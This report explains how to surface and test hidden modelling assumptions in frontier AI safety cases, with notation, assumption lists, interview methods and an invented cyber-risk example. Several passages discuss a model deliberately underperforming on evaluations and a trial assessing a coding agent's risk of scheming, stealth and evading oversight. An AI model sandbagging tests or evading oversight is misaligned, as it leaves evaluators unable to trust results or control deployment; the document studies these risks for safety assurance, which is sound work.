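# Eliciting and testing the modelling assumptions in safety cases for AI systems

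## What a safety case assumes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation, rail and offshore energy write safety cases before large decisions, such as whether to build a plant or license a design, and a regulator or another reviewer then examines the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, regulators had mostly checked designs against fixed rules, which gave companies little reason to examine the safety of a system as a whole. With a safety case, the system instead counts as unsafe until its developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. Practitioners mostly believe the method works, but there is little empirical evidence of its effect, and critics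 have long warned that safety cases can give false assurance.

AI developers and governments took up the idea of safety cases around 2024 for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. That year AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, announced plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, and warned that authors would have to assume the results of future experiments. Difficulties remain even for existing systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover a model's abilities only after training it, and that a company building on another firm's model can't control when the supplier updates it. Safety engineers already maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses.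 For AI, they also have to check whether earlier assumptions still hold.

A modelling assumption is something people accept as true about the system, its users or the world so that they can complete a step of the argument or a calculation. Some of these assumptions appear in the safety case, but others are known only to the people who built the system, tested it or described the threats, and reviewers cannot question them until someone writes them down.

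### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system or the world that is either true or false. Evidence is a record that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, or from several smaller claims to a larger one. Lee and colleagues describe the argument as connecting the claim to what we know "or are assuming". Most assumptions enter the safety case through the argument.

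In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through a safety case about hacking, whose top claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They divide that risk into conventional attacks and new kinds of attack. For conventional attacks, they describe risk models that each specify an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the system is as good as a "cybersecurity apprentice" at helping a person without technical expertise find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can test that directly, so evaluators substitute capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The lowest-level claim is a measurable result, such as the system scoring no higher than the apprentice baseline on a set of these exercises.

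Each step down from the top claim needs an assumption. Splitting a risk into parts assumes that the parts cover all of it, and replacing real attacks with exercises assumes that the exercises and test conditions represent real attacks. Goemans and colleagues also assume, in a footnote to one of their diagrams, that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. A reader could easily miss this assumption, and the conclusion could depend on it.

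### How the two notations mark assumptions

Authors often draw a safety case as a diagram. One of the two common notations, the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), began at the University of York in the early 1990s. In the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a rectangle holds a goal, which is the GSN term for a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a circle holds a solution, which refers to an item of evidence. An oval with the letter A holds an assumption, which SCSC defines as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". In SCSC's example, engineers argue that a system is safe because they have eliminated every hazard, and the oval beside that strategy holds the assumption that they have identified all credible hazards.

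An assumption in GSN applies to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches it, so the author does not repeat it further down. This keeps diagrams readable, but a specialist who reviews only a lower branch, such as the test results for one hazard, may be relying on an assumption that appears on a different sheet.

The other notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has fewer parts. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, by Adelard, the consultancy that developed it, lists the three elements in the notation's name but no separate symbol for an assumption. Goemans and colleagues, who use CAE, draw an assumption as a side-claim, an extra claim attached to the argument that depends on it. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the same use of side-claims in Assurance 2.0, a newer method built on CAE.

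In practice, a side-claim can have its own supporting evidence, while a GSN assumption has no support within the diagram. Goemans and colleagues, for example, ask for expert opinion or baseline experiments to show that the exercises are good stand-ins for real attacks. Adelard notes, in its description of GSN, that an author may use an assumption to mark a matter that another party will settle, in which case somebody has to check that the other party did so. The two are still closely related. When SCSC translates GSN into a shared data format for safety arguments, an assumption becomes an ordinary claim labelled "assumed". Neither notation helps with an assumption that nobody has noticed.

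### Parameter, structural and completeness assumptions

NUREG-1855, guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first issued in 2009 and later revised, distinguishes three types of uncertainty about a model, which concern the values of its inputs, its form, and what it leaves out. Analysts usually have to make assumptions to proceed despite these uncertainties, and the assumptions fall into the same three types.

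A parameter assumption concerns the value of a quantity already in the model. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of improvement in prompting and scaffolding, the software that lets an AI model use tools and work in steps. The safety case has to assume how much ability that year will add, and this is a parameter assumption. The developer must write a new safety case once improvements exceed the allowance.

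A structural assumption concerns which quantities are in the model and how they depend on each other. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated how much confidence a small piece of a hacking safety case could support. The piece had seven components, and 95% confidence in the overall claim required 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that all seven are necessary. Barrett and colleagues caution that an argument with several separate lines of support for one claim might give a different result with the same inputs.

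A completeness assumption is the belief that nothing important, such as a threat or a use, has been left out. The split into conventional and new kinds of attack depends on one. Goemans and colleagues accept that nobody can list attacks of a kind not yet seen, so they ask the developer to monitor for them after release and revise the safety case if any appear. The NRC similarly distinguishes risks that analysts know they left out, which they can put an upper bound on, from risks that nobody has recognised, for which they must rely on other protections, such as safety margins.

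The first two types can overlap. The NRC acknowledges that changing a parameter's value sometimes amounts to a small change in the model's form. The distinction is still useful, because an analyst can try other parameter values far more easily than other models, and cannot vary something that is missing.

### Telling assumptions from evidence and defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim. Suppose evaluators give a model 50 practice break-ins and it completes three. The developer cites this score as evidence that the model cannot break into real company networks, which assumes that the practice systems resemble real ones.

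Writers on argumentation commonly distinguish three kinds of defeater, and each would apply to a different part of this argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, for example that a customer has already used the model to break into a real network. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for example that a server fault cut half of the test runs short. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the score supports the claim, even if the score is accurate, for example that real attackers would give the model tools that the evaluators withheld. This last example denies the argument's assumption. Any assumption can be denied, but the denial is a defeater only once somebody has stated a reason for it. In GSN, a reviewer can draw a dashed arrow to show a challenge to any element, including an assumption, and a cross marks an element that the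 challenge has defeated.

Machine learning practitioners find these distinctions hard to keep. In *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners, who often dealt with assumptions only in reaction to events and recorded them vaguely. The researchers suggest using informal logic, the study of everyday reasoning, to treat an assumption as a stated or unstated premise and ask which conclusion it supports. Sometimes the person who made the assumption never put the argument into words. For example, a developer might leave certain texts out of the training data, and a safety expert would later have to reconstruct why that seemed reasonable.

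On this view, the same sentence can be an assumption in one safety case and a supported claim in another. For example, "the practice systems resemble real ones" is an assumption until somebody compares them. Evidence also relies on assumptions. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is an inference about ability that presupposes a theory of what ability is, and they show by experiment that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling choices.

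### An early list for AI testing

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) was an early attempt to list the assumptions behind safety arguments based on AI tests. It starts from the procedure in the published safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Evaluators identify the ways a model could cause harm, design proxies for the dangerous tasks, and try to get the model to do them. If the model cannot do them, the developer infers that it is safe to deploy. For future models, evaluators look for precursor capabilities, milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and the developer stops when they appear. Barnett and Thiergart found three assumptions behind tests of existing models and seven behind forecasts for future ones, and they do not present the list as exhaustive.

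| Models | Assumption | Can a developer justify it? (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | Evaluators have considered every relevant way to cause harm | Perhaps for misuse by people; much harder for AI acting on its own |
| Existing | A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous task | Potentially for misuse; no clear way for AI acting on its own |
| Existing | Evaluators have brought out the model's full ability | Perhaps for misuse; no clear way for AI acting on its own |
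| Future | Evaluators have considered every way the next models could cause harm | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for AI acting on its own |
| Future | The proxy tasks measure the precursor capabilities | Much the same difficulties as for existing models |
| Future | Dangerous capabilities cannot develop without the precursors | Not at present |
| Future | Evaluators have brought out the precursor capabilities in full | Much the same difficulties as for existing models |
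| Future | The gap in computing power between precursor and danger is wide enough to catch the warning | No |
| Future | Evaluators track everything that raises capability | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
| Future | Forecasts from the tests are accurate enough | Not without a track record, which did not exist |

Most of the assumptions in the table differ between misuse and autonomous action. For misuse, evaluators must understand the threats as well as human attackers do and get at least as much out of the model. A developer can give evaluators an advantage by providing a version without safety training and letting them fine-tune it, while the public gets only monitored access. For a model acting on its own, evaluators have no human baseline. They would have to find something close to the limit of its ability, and the model might deliberately underperform. It might also reach a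 dangerous result in a way that no human would and that does not require the skill that the proxy task tests.

The assumptions about precursors are weak for a different reason. Barnett and Thiergart saw no reliable method for predicting the order in which abilities emerge as developers train larger models. A precursor and the dangerous ability might share a cause and emerge together, leaving developers no time to stop between them. The standard for such assumptions can be high. Barrett and colleagues calculated that if a forecast needed all seven of its assumptions, and they were independent, each would have to be 99.3% certain for the forecast to be 95% certain.

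Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and justify each one, withholding only what would help attackers. Outside experts would review the justifications. Under the proposal, development should stop if tests show unacceptable danger, or if the developer fails to list its assumptions or justify them adequately. Even when the assumptions fail, Barnett and Thiergart would still run the tests, but would not let a developer cite the results as proof of safety.

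The second condition for stopping is contentious. According to the table, no developer in 2024 could have used tests to justify the claim that a future model would not be dangerous on its own, so a strict regulator would have had to halt that work. Readers who think the danger is remote will see this as a flaw in the proposal, but Barnett and Thiergart think a halt is the right response when nobody can complete the argument. A developer might also argue from safeguards, or from evidence that the model will behave well even if it is capable of harm. Those arguments rest on other assumptions, which this list does not cover.

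Later researchers have developed the proposal more than they have disputed it. *Audit Cards* (2025) cites Barnett and Thiergart and asks auditors to justify their methods and report their assumptions, including how a test relates to real outcomes. Jo and Wilson offer an "Evaluation Card" for a similar purpose. The most detailed version is in *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a thirteen-part declaration that evaluators complete before they open the final test data. They write one precise claim, list plausible defeaters and assign responsibility for the evidence. They also check that the conclusion of each step in the argument exactly matches the premise of the next, including the population and the period.

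Advice on bringing out a model's full ability has become more specific. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends that evaluators name the tier of attacker they have in mind, match their effort to that tier and register the match in advance. Reviewers have also begun to look for such reasoning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked one company down for not justifying that its testers' efforts match those of attackers. This helps developers to declare assumptions and to justify some of those about misuse. But a form cannot supply the missing knowledge about precursors, so the 2024 verdicts on those assumptions still need an answer.

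### A running example

The following safety case and its numbers are invented for illustration. A developer wants to release a coding model and claims that the release will add less than $10 million a year to the losses caused by small groups of cybercriminals that break into company networks and demand a ransom. Four teams each supplied one number.

| Quantity | Value | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
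| Attacks per year | 100 | Threat intelligence team |
| Success rate without the model | 10% | Incident response team |
| Loss per successful attack | $1 million | Economics team |
| Success rate with the model | 12% | Model evaluation team |

The author of the safety case multiplies them. Without the model, 100 attacks at a 10% success rate and $1 million each cost the victims $10 million a year. With the model, the success rate rises to 12% and the cost to $12 million. The added loss is $2 million a year, a fifth of the limit. (The limit applies to the increase, and it is a coincidence that the losses without the model are also $10 million.)

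In CAE terms, the claim is that the added loss stays below $10 million, the evidence is the four teams' reports, and the argument is the multiplication. The four values are parameter assumptions, and each has a team that can defend it. The author wrote the formula after the reports arrived and did not send it to the teams.

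## Choosing the contributors and drawing out their assumptions

In the running example, each team can defend its own number, but nobody has checked that the four numbers rest on compatible assumptions. The incident response team may have counted attacks on large companies while the economics team estimated the cost of attacks on small ones, and neither team would know. An interviewer has to go back to the contributors to find such a mismatch. A contributor is anyone whose work or judgement the safety case relies on, whether or not they wrote any of it.

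The procedure has six steps:

1. Trace every claim and every number to the person it came from.
2. Add people from training, deployment, security and operations, even if the safety case does not cite them.
3. Interview each person alone.
4. Merge the lists of assumptions, with a note of who named each one.
5. Discuss the merged list as a group.
6. Let each person revise their own entries.

The steps draw on environmental assessment, military planning, earthquake studies and group psychology. Most have some track record in their own field, but the full sequence is a proposal that has not been tried on an AI safety case.

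### Tracing the numbers to people

The interviewer starts from the evidence at the bottom of the safety case and asks who produced each item, who chose the method, and who decided that the result supports the claim. These are often different people. For example, the model evaluation team supplied the 12% success rate, but the author decided that it could be used in the same formula as the threat intelligence team's 100 attacks.

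Some of the people who helped produce a number may work outside the company. In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands reported a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead power lines. A ministry then asked RIVM, the national public health institute, how many cases the lines would cause if the link were causal. RIVM calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, in a country with about 110 a year. Other researchers later identified 35 assumptions in this calculation and held a workshop, with RIVM's own experts present, to complete and rank the list (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012, *What do I make of your Latinorum?*). Participants found that the most troublesome assumptions came in before RIVM's own model, with numbers from other disciplines, such as the relative risk, which epidemiologists had estimated by pooling international studies.

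An interviewer who asked only about RIVM's own equations would have missed these. An AI developer also borrows numbers, such as an insurer's figure for the cost of an attack or another laboratory's benchmark score. If the interviewer cannot reach whoever produced a number, someone who knows that field can at least describe the assumptions usually behind such numbers.

### Adding people from the system's whole life

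Tracing finds only the people whose work the safety case already uses. Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that much of the work on AI safety cases starts too late. Many published examples cover only deployment or include little about development. A developer who follows them argues that the system is safe because pre-release tests found no serious problem. Aircraft makers instead point to engineering decisions throughout the design that reduced the chance of harm, and treat tests, such as firing birds into an engine, as one step among many.

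The three researchers sketch how this might work for an AI model that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The developer cannot remove every dangerous text from the training data because there is too much data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. That method is imperfect, so the developer adds another round of safety training. Training on human feedback can also make a model more likely to flatter its users, and somebody has to accept that risk.

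Their argument concerns the evidence that a safety case should contain, but it applies equally to interviews. If the system's safety depends on which texts somebody filtered out two years ago, that person knows best what they assumed at the time. The comparison with aircraft is limited, because an engineer can predict much more from the design of a wing than an AI developer can from the plan for a training run, and a training team may be unable to explain why its model behaves as it does. But the team can still say what it filtered, how it checked the filter, and what it skipped to meet the deadline.

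In the running example, the interviewer might add these people:

| Person | Question |
|---|---|
| Training lead | Which texts about breaking into networks did you remove, and how did you check? |
| Deployment manager | Who can use the model, and can a customer switch off its safeguards? |
| Security engineer | Could somebody steal the model and run it without our monitoring? |
| Operations staff | How soon would you notice an attack, and who could stop it at night? |
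| A customer | Which tools and company systems will you connect to the model? |

Customers belong on the list because they may use the model under conditions the developer never considered. For example, a developer might rely on its own staff to monitor the model, but a customer who buys the model would not have those staff.

Saltelli and colleagues would go further and include citizens and others with a stake in the result. They recommend explaining the model in layers, from a simple account to the technical detail, so that non-specialists can take part. In one study of the costs of a possible nuclear accident, however, stakeholders who were shown the list of 30 calculation steps and assumptions judged the assumptions implausible or contentious, and largely refused to accept the model as a guide to policy. A developer may not welcome such objections, but it would be better to hear them before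 release.

### Why to ask each person alone first

Experiments on group decisions suggest that putting everyone in a room and asking what the safety case assumes would work badly, although it would be quicker. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full information. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member saw only some of that candidate's strengths, although the group as a whole had them all. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate. Members tended to discuss what they all knew already, and to support the candidate they had favoured at the start.

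Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012), a meta-analysis of 65 studies, found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of the information that not every member had. Another meta-analysis, *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009), found that teams share more when their members already know the same things, even though they need to share least then.

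A safety case resembles a hidden profile, since each team holds facts that the others lack. But participants in hidden-profile experiments chose from a few given answers, whereas contributors to a safety case have to list assumptions themselves. Research on brainstorming is closer to that task. Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991) reviewed it in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* and found that people who work separately and then pool their ideas produce more than the same number of people talking together. One likely reason is that only one person in a group can speak at a time. None of these studies measured whether people notice their own assumptions, so the evidence is indirect, but all of it favours interviewing contributors separately.

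### Walking through the calculation

The most direct way to question people about a number is to follow the calculation that produced it. *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments* (Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen, 2005) developed this approach for the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, now called PBL. The agency makes its forecasts with a chain of models that starts with population and economic growth and ends with, for example, the number of deaths from air pollution. PBL's guide *Goals and use* notes that analysts have to make many assumptions to connect one model to the next. One model's output often does not fit the next model's input, for example because the two work at different scales.

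The interviewer first reconstructs the chain of steps from documents and conversations and writes it down. The interviewer then asks what the analyst assumed in carrying out each step, and whether that assumption depends on others. The second question matters because a stated assumption often depends on several unstated ones. Other analysts then check the list of assumptions, since everyone has blind spots.

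Kloprogge and colleagues tried the method on two forecasts the agency had already published, one about how much longer the growing season would become and the other about deaths and emergency hospital admissions from ozone. They listed 23 assumptions behind the first and 24 behind the second. Some were narrow, such as the assumption that the global background level of ozone stays constant. Others concerned the whole exercise, such as the assumption that the length of the growing season was worth reporting. The experts at the workshop counted both of these assumptions among the weak links.

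Nine participants filled in an evaluation form. In general they found it easy to identify assumptions, and all of them thought they had found the main ones. Several said that the analysis gave them unexpected insights, although three members of the ozone group did not find the results surprising. Some in the other group wanted a fuller description of the chain, so it makes sense to send one before the interview. Three experts had dropped out of the ozone group at the last minute, leaving it without their knowledge of parts of the chain. The remaining members still believed they had found everything important, but this was hard for them to judge without that knowledge or an independent list to compare with theirs.

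In a safety case for an AI system, the chain might run from choosing the test tasks to scoring the system's attempts, turning the scores into a success rate, and putting that rate into a formula. A walk-through is good at finding assumptions inside such a chain, but weaker on decisions people made before they started calculating. Saltelli and colleagues recommend an "assumption hunting" attitude partly for this reason. They warn that modellers may weigh an assumption carefully at the beginning, only for the model's users to forget it later.

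### Asking what would change if a belief were false

A walk-through can produce more assumptions than anyone has time to examine. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) offers a test for finding the ones that matter. An assumption is important if its being false would force the planners to change the plan significantly. Dewar and his colleagues worked at RAND, an American research institute, and helped the US Army to plan up to 30 years ahead.

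The test sometimes gives unexpected results. The Army's planners assumed that they would fight alongside other countries' forces, and the Army had spent a great deal on preparing for it. But its plans would stay the same if it had to fight alone, so Dewar and colleagues did not count this assumption as important. The planners also assumed that the Army's long-range weapons would work well enough to matter in battle, and the plan would be in serious trouble if they did not.

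Dewar and colleagues look for unwritten assumptions by identifying choices in the plan. "We will stress offensive operations" is a choice because an army could stress defence instead, so an interviewer can ask what the planners believe about the world that makes attack the better option. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is much less useful because hardly any army would plan for the opposite. Dewar and colleagues also look for missing alternatives. If a plan relies heavily on a weapon and never discusses what to do if the weapon fails, the planners have probably assumed that it will work.

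Dewar and colleagues read the Army's documents, interviewed their writers, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions. Fifteen were explicit in the documents and eight were implicit. Dewar and colleagues published nine of the 23 as examples and remarked that only the implicit ones among those nine were arguably important. Nine examples from one plan are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to rely on the assumptions that authors choose to declare.

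Planners may not recognise an implicit assumption, or they may know about it and keep quiet. The Army's planners had assumed, without saying so, that the United States would still have a separate army in 15 years. Dewar and colleagues class this as a suppressed assumption and think it useful to review such assumptions now and then, in private if necessary. An AI company may have suppressed assumptions too, for example that the tests will finish before the launch date, or that managers will delay the launch if the results are bad. The possibility of suppressed assumptions is another reason to interview people alone.

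In a safety case, the method starts from sentences such as "we tested the model with its safeguards switched on". The interviewer asks what has to be true for that to be the right choice, and whether the claim would still hold if that assumption were false. "We tested the model thoroughly", like the sentence about high-quality soldiers, yields no assumptions to examine.

No experiment has proved that assumption-based planning works better than ordinary planning. Dewar and colleagues admit that a planning method's value can't be proved in the short term, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. By 1993, planners of Army doctrine and personnel had used it. RAND's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

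### Imagining that the decision has proved wrong

Both methods so far start from something written, such as a calculation or a plan. Contributors can also start from an imagined failure. The interviewer asks them to suppose that the developer released the system and it caused serious harm, and then to explain how that happened. Managers call this a pre-mortem.

A premortem differs from asking what might go wrong because the contributor has to treat the failure as certain. In *Back to the Future*, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people gave longer explanations, with more concrete events, for outcomes they took to be certain than for outcomes that might or might not happen. Whether the outcome lay in the past or the future made little difference. A longer explanation need not be correct, but an interviewer can use the extra detail to find unstated assumptions.

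*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes several questions for drawing out the assumptions of people who decide whether to use an AI system. In one, they suppose that their decision has proved unsafe after six months and describe what they misjudged. In another, they play a saboteur inside the company who wants it to make a bad decision. In a third, they suppose that they accepted a risk on the technical team's word, but the team never properly understood it. The third is useful for a safety case with many contributors, because most of them rely on somebody else's work and rarely ask what that person was unsure of.

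### Merging the lists and separating the roles

When combining the lists after the interviews, the interviewer should merge two entries only if both people agree that they mean the same thing, since people may describe the same assumption in different words or use the same words for different things. It also helps to mark the assumptions that only one person named and discuss those first, because groups in the hidden-profile experiments tended to neglect information that only one member had.

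Group discussion can make people agree for good or bad reasons. Kloprogge and colleagues asked experts to score how well founded each assumption was. The ozone group had time to discuss only half of the assumptions before scoring, and its members agreed more about those. They may have learned from each other's arguments or just drifted towards a consensus, and the workshop was too small to show which. Kloprogge and colleagues still recommend discussion before scoring, with a facilitator who keeps the group from agreeing too quickly. If people write down their views before the discussion and revise them alone afterwards, the record at least shows who changed their mind, and the interviewer can ask why.

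Engineers who estimate earthquake hazards at nuclear sites have a more formal way to run such discussions. In the 1980s, two large studies of the central and eastern United States gave very different results for some of the same power plants. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) looked into the problem and published a procedure in 1997. It had concluded that many of the main pitfalls in such studies lay in how people ran them, and fewer in the seismology. SSHAC's procedure gives experts separate roles:

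- A proponent argues for a particular model or value, for example that a certain fault could produce an earthquake of magnitude 7.
- An evaluator examines the data and all the competing models, questions the proponents about their weak points, and judges each model on its merits.
- An integrator combines the evaluations into one description of the uncertainty, which has to cover the full range of technically defensible views and not just the integrator's favourite.

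The same person may take different roles at different times, and in many studies one team does both the evaluation and the integration, but everyone must make clear which role they are in. A seismologist can argue for her own model, but when she acts as an evaluator she must judge it as strictly as anyone else's. Separate reviewers follow the work from the start and check that the team has considered the full range of views.

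In the running example, the model evaluation team would be the proponent of the 12% figure. Someone with similar skills from another team, or from outside the company, would evaluate it. The author of the safety case could act as integrator and would then have to represent both the figure and the doubts about it. A small company may struggle to find enough people for these roles.

The NRC has based its own guidance on the procedure, which has a long record in practice. The case for separate roles rests more on that experience than on experiments. Using the procedure for AI safety cases is only a proposal, and evaluators of a new AI model may have just a few months of test results to help them decide which views are defensible, while seismologists can draw on a long record of earthquakes. SSHAC also designed the roles mainly to produce probability distributions.

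### A trial with a fictional robotics company

The questions about a failed decision come from a larger trial that Barrett and colleagues published in August 2026. They were concerned that a safety case no longer shows that anybody understands the system, because companies work under time pressure and an AI model can write a coherent-looking document that nobody has thought through. Barrett and colleagues therefore ask decision-makers to show that they understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why they are making it rather than another. Three of their tools are useful for drawing out assumptions.

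The first is a search for simplifications that are "true enough", which the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls felicitous falsehoods. Physicists know that no surface is frictionless, but they learn a lot by pretending that one is. Unlike an ordinary assumption, which may turn out to be true, a felicitous falsehood is something people already know is inaccurate, so they have to show that the inaccuracy does not matter for the decision. An interviewer can ask people which parts of their work are not literally true, which may be easier to answer than what they assume.

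The second tool is a register of what the decision-maker does not understand. Each entry records how well they understand the item and whether the decision depends on it. They can leave a gap alone if the decision does not depend on it. Otherwise, they have to close the gap, explain why they can rely on somebody else's understanding, or hold off on the decision.

The third is unease. A decision-maker who feels uncomfortable about the case without knowing why writes the feeling down, which prompts a search for an unexamined assumption or an awkward fact that somebody has played down. If the decision-maker is still uneasy after the search, the unease becomes a defeater.

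Four team members tried the method over 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. They imagined that a company called RobotCorp, whose robots work next to people, wanted to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 model to write the robots' software. They studied the risk of scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues its own aims. They began with a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for the model. One of the researchers behind the trial had already led a critical review of that safety case.

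The team tested four simplifications from that safety case and found that none was accurate enough. One treated a human employee's stealth as equivalent to an AI's. Another assumed that a model without stealth or awareness of its situation could not cause unacceptable harm. The team turned three of the four into defeaters because the evidence for them was too weak. It had already replaced the fourth, which assumed that oversight that works on employees also works on an AI. Google DeepMind could also rely on its own internal oversight, which a customer such as RobotCorp does not have.

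The team then compared its case with British government guidance on employees who betray their organisation. The comparison revealed risks the team had not considered, such as an AI influencing staff or helping an outsider get into the company's systems. In the end, the team changed the decision RobotCorp had to make from whether to use the agent to whether to pay for more safety controls and evidence.

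In the registers, two members who had worked on the case admitted that they did not fully understand it. One, in the role of decision-maker, knew only in outline what the model's internal architecture did, but judged that the decision did not depend on it. The other did not understand at all how the team had arrived at its main target, a chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months, even though the decision depended on this. A third member felt uneasy because the argument for code oversight seemed so complete, with five controls that each closed a different gap, and suspected that a well-built argument can make people feel they understand it before they do.

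For the second scenario, the team sketched the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which holds that superintelligent AI built with current techniques would wipe out humanity. The team accepted all four simplifications it tested, although it noted a possible defeater for the simplification that AI becomes more capable with more computing power and data. Another was that people should model an AI trained by reinforcement learning as seeking power. Many researchers would dispute that, so the verdict "true enough" seems to depend a good deal on who gives it.

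Barrett and colleagues conclude that people can apply the method and that it produces new ideas. They also say what they did not test. They wrote more than thirty tests of a decision-maker's understanding, such as finding errors that an expert has planted in the safety case, but nobody took them. RobotCorp's new controls existed only on paper, so the team had no evidence about them to weigh, and it did not produce a decision-maker's statement for the second scenario. The team also tried the method on its own work without a comparison group, so another team might have found the same problems in 12 weeks of ordinary review.

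### One interview from the running example

The interviewer meets the head of the model evaluation team alone, with the team's report and the author's formula on the table. (The details are invented, like the rest of the example.)

They start by going through how the team calculated the 12%. The team's testers tried to break into 100 practice networks without the model and succeeded in 30. With the model they succeeded in 36, a fifth more. The team applied that increase to the incident response team's figure of 10% and got 12%. The interviewer asks what the team assumed in the last step. The head of evaluation answers that they assumed the model helps as much on real networks as on practice ones, and adds that the practice networks had no staff watching for intruders.

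The interviewer then asks what "without the model" meant. The testers had used no AI at all. She had assumed that the criminals behind the 10% figure also worked without AI, but only the incident response team would know. If some of the criminals were already using other models, the 10% figure already reflects some help from AI, and adding a fifth to it may be wrong.

Next the interviewer looks for choices in the report and finds that the team tested the model with its safeguards on. This was the right choice only if attackers cannot get around the safeguards. The head of evaluation doubts that the claim would hold if they could. It would fail if the success rate rose to 20%, because losses from 100 attacks would then be $20 million a year, $10 million more than without the model, and the added loss would no longer be below the limit.

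Finally, the interviewer asks her to imagine that a year has passed and the added loss is far above $10 million, even though her 12% was correct. She says groups that had never tried to attack anyone must have started. The interviewer then shows her the formula for the first time, which assumes 100 attacks both with and without the model. If the number with the model doubled to 200, the cost would be $24 million and the added loss $14 million.

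They write down four assumptions before she leaves:

| Assumption | Type | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model raises the success rate by a fifth on real networks, as it did on practice networks | Parameter | Model evaluation and incident response teams |
| The attackers behind the 10% figure used no AI | Parameter | Incident response team |
| Attackers cannot get around the safeguards | Completeness | Deployment manager and security engineer |
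| Releasing the model changes neither the number of attacks nor the loss from each one | Structural | Threat intelligence and economics teams |

The fourth assumption had no owner, because the author introduced it when writing the formula. When the threat intelligence team sees it on the merged list, its members, who had not been asked for a forecast, explain that 100 was the number of attacks in the previous year.

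## Finding assumptions that several arguments share

The merged list records who named each assumption, but not which arguments would fail if it were false. This gap matters most when a developer gives several separate arguments, or legs, for the same claim, as engineers did for the software in the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) reports that one leg relied on the quality of the design process and the other on direct evaluation of the finished system.

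AI developers reason in a similar way when they stack several safeguards so that one can work if another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists this approach, known as defence in depth, among its core principles, and that it can greatly reduce the chance of failure. But stacking safeguards, like combining argument legs, works only if they do not all fail for the same reason.

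### Building the table

Suppose the developer in the running example wants more support for its claim that the release will add less than $10 million a year to losses. It adds two legs to the calculation. One is that staff will monitor how people use the model and close criminals' accounts before they do much damage. The other is that the company released a slightly weaker model a year ago and attacks did not increase. (These legs are invented too.)

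The author lists the assumptions in rows and the legs in columns. For each cell, the author asks whoever is responsible for the leg whether the leg would still hold if the assumption were false, and marks the cell if it would not.

| Assumption | Calculation | Monitoring | Earlier release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The practice networks resemble real ones | ✓ | | |
| Staff act on every alert within a day | | ✓ | |
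| Victims report most attacks | ✓ | | ✓ |
| The language model used as a judge can recognise an attack | ✓ | ✓ | |
| The attackers are groups that already break into networks | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Testing brought out the model's full ability | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Only the last row has three marks, because all three arguments fail if the testers missed some of the model's ability. The calculation uses the success rate from the tests, and the monitoring staff built their filter around the methods the model used in those tests. The earlier release is reassuring only if the new model is not much stronger than the old one, which the company checked with another test.

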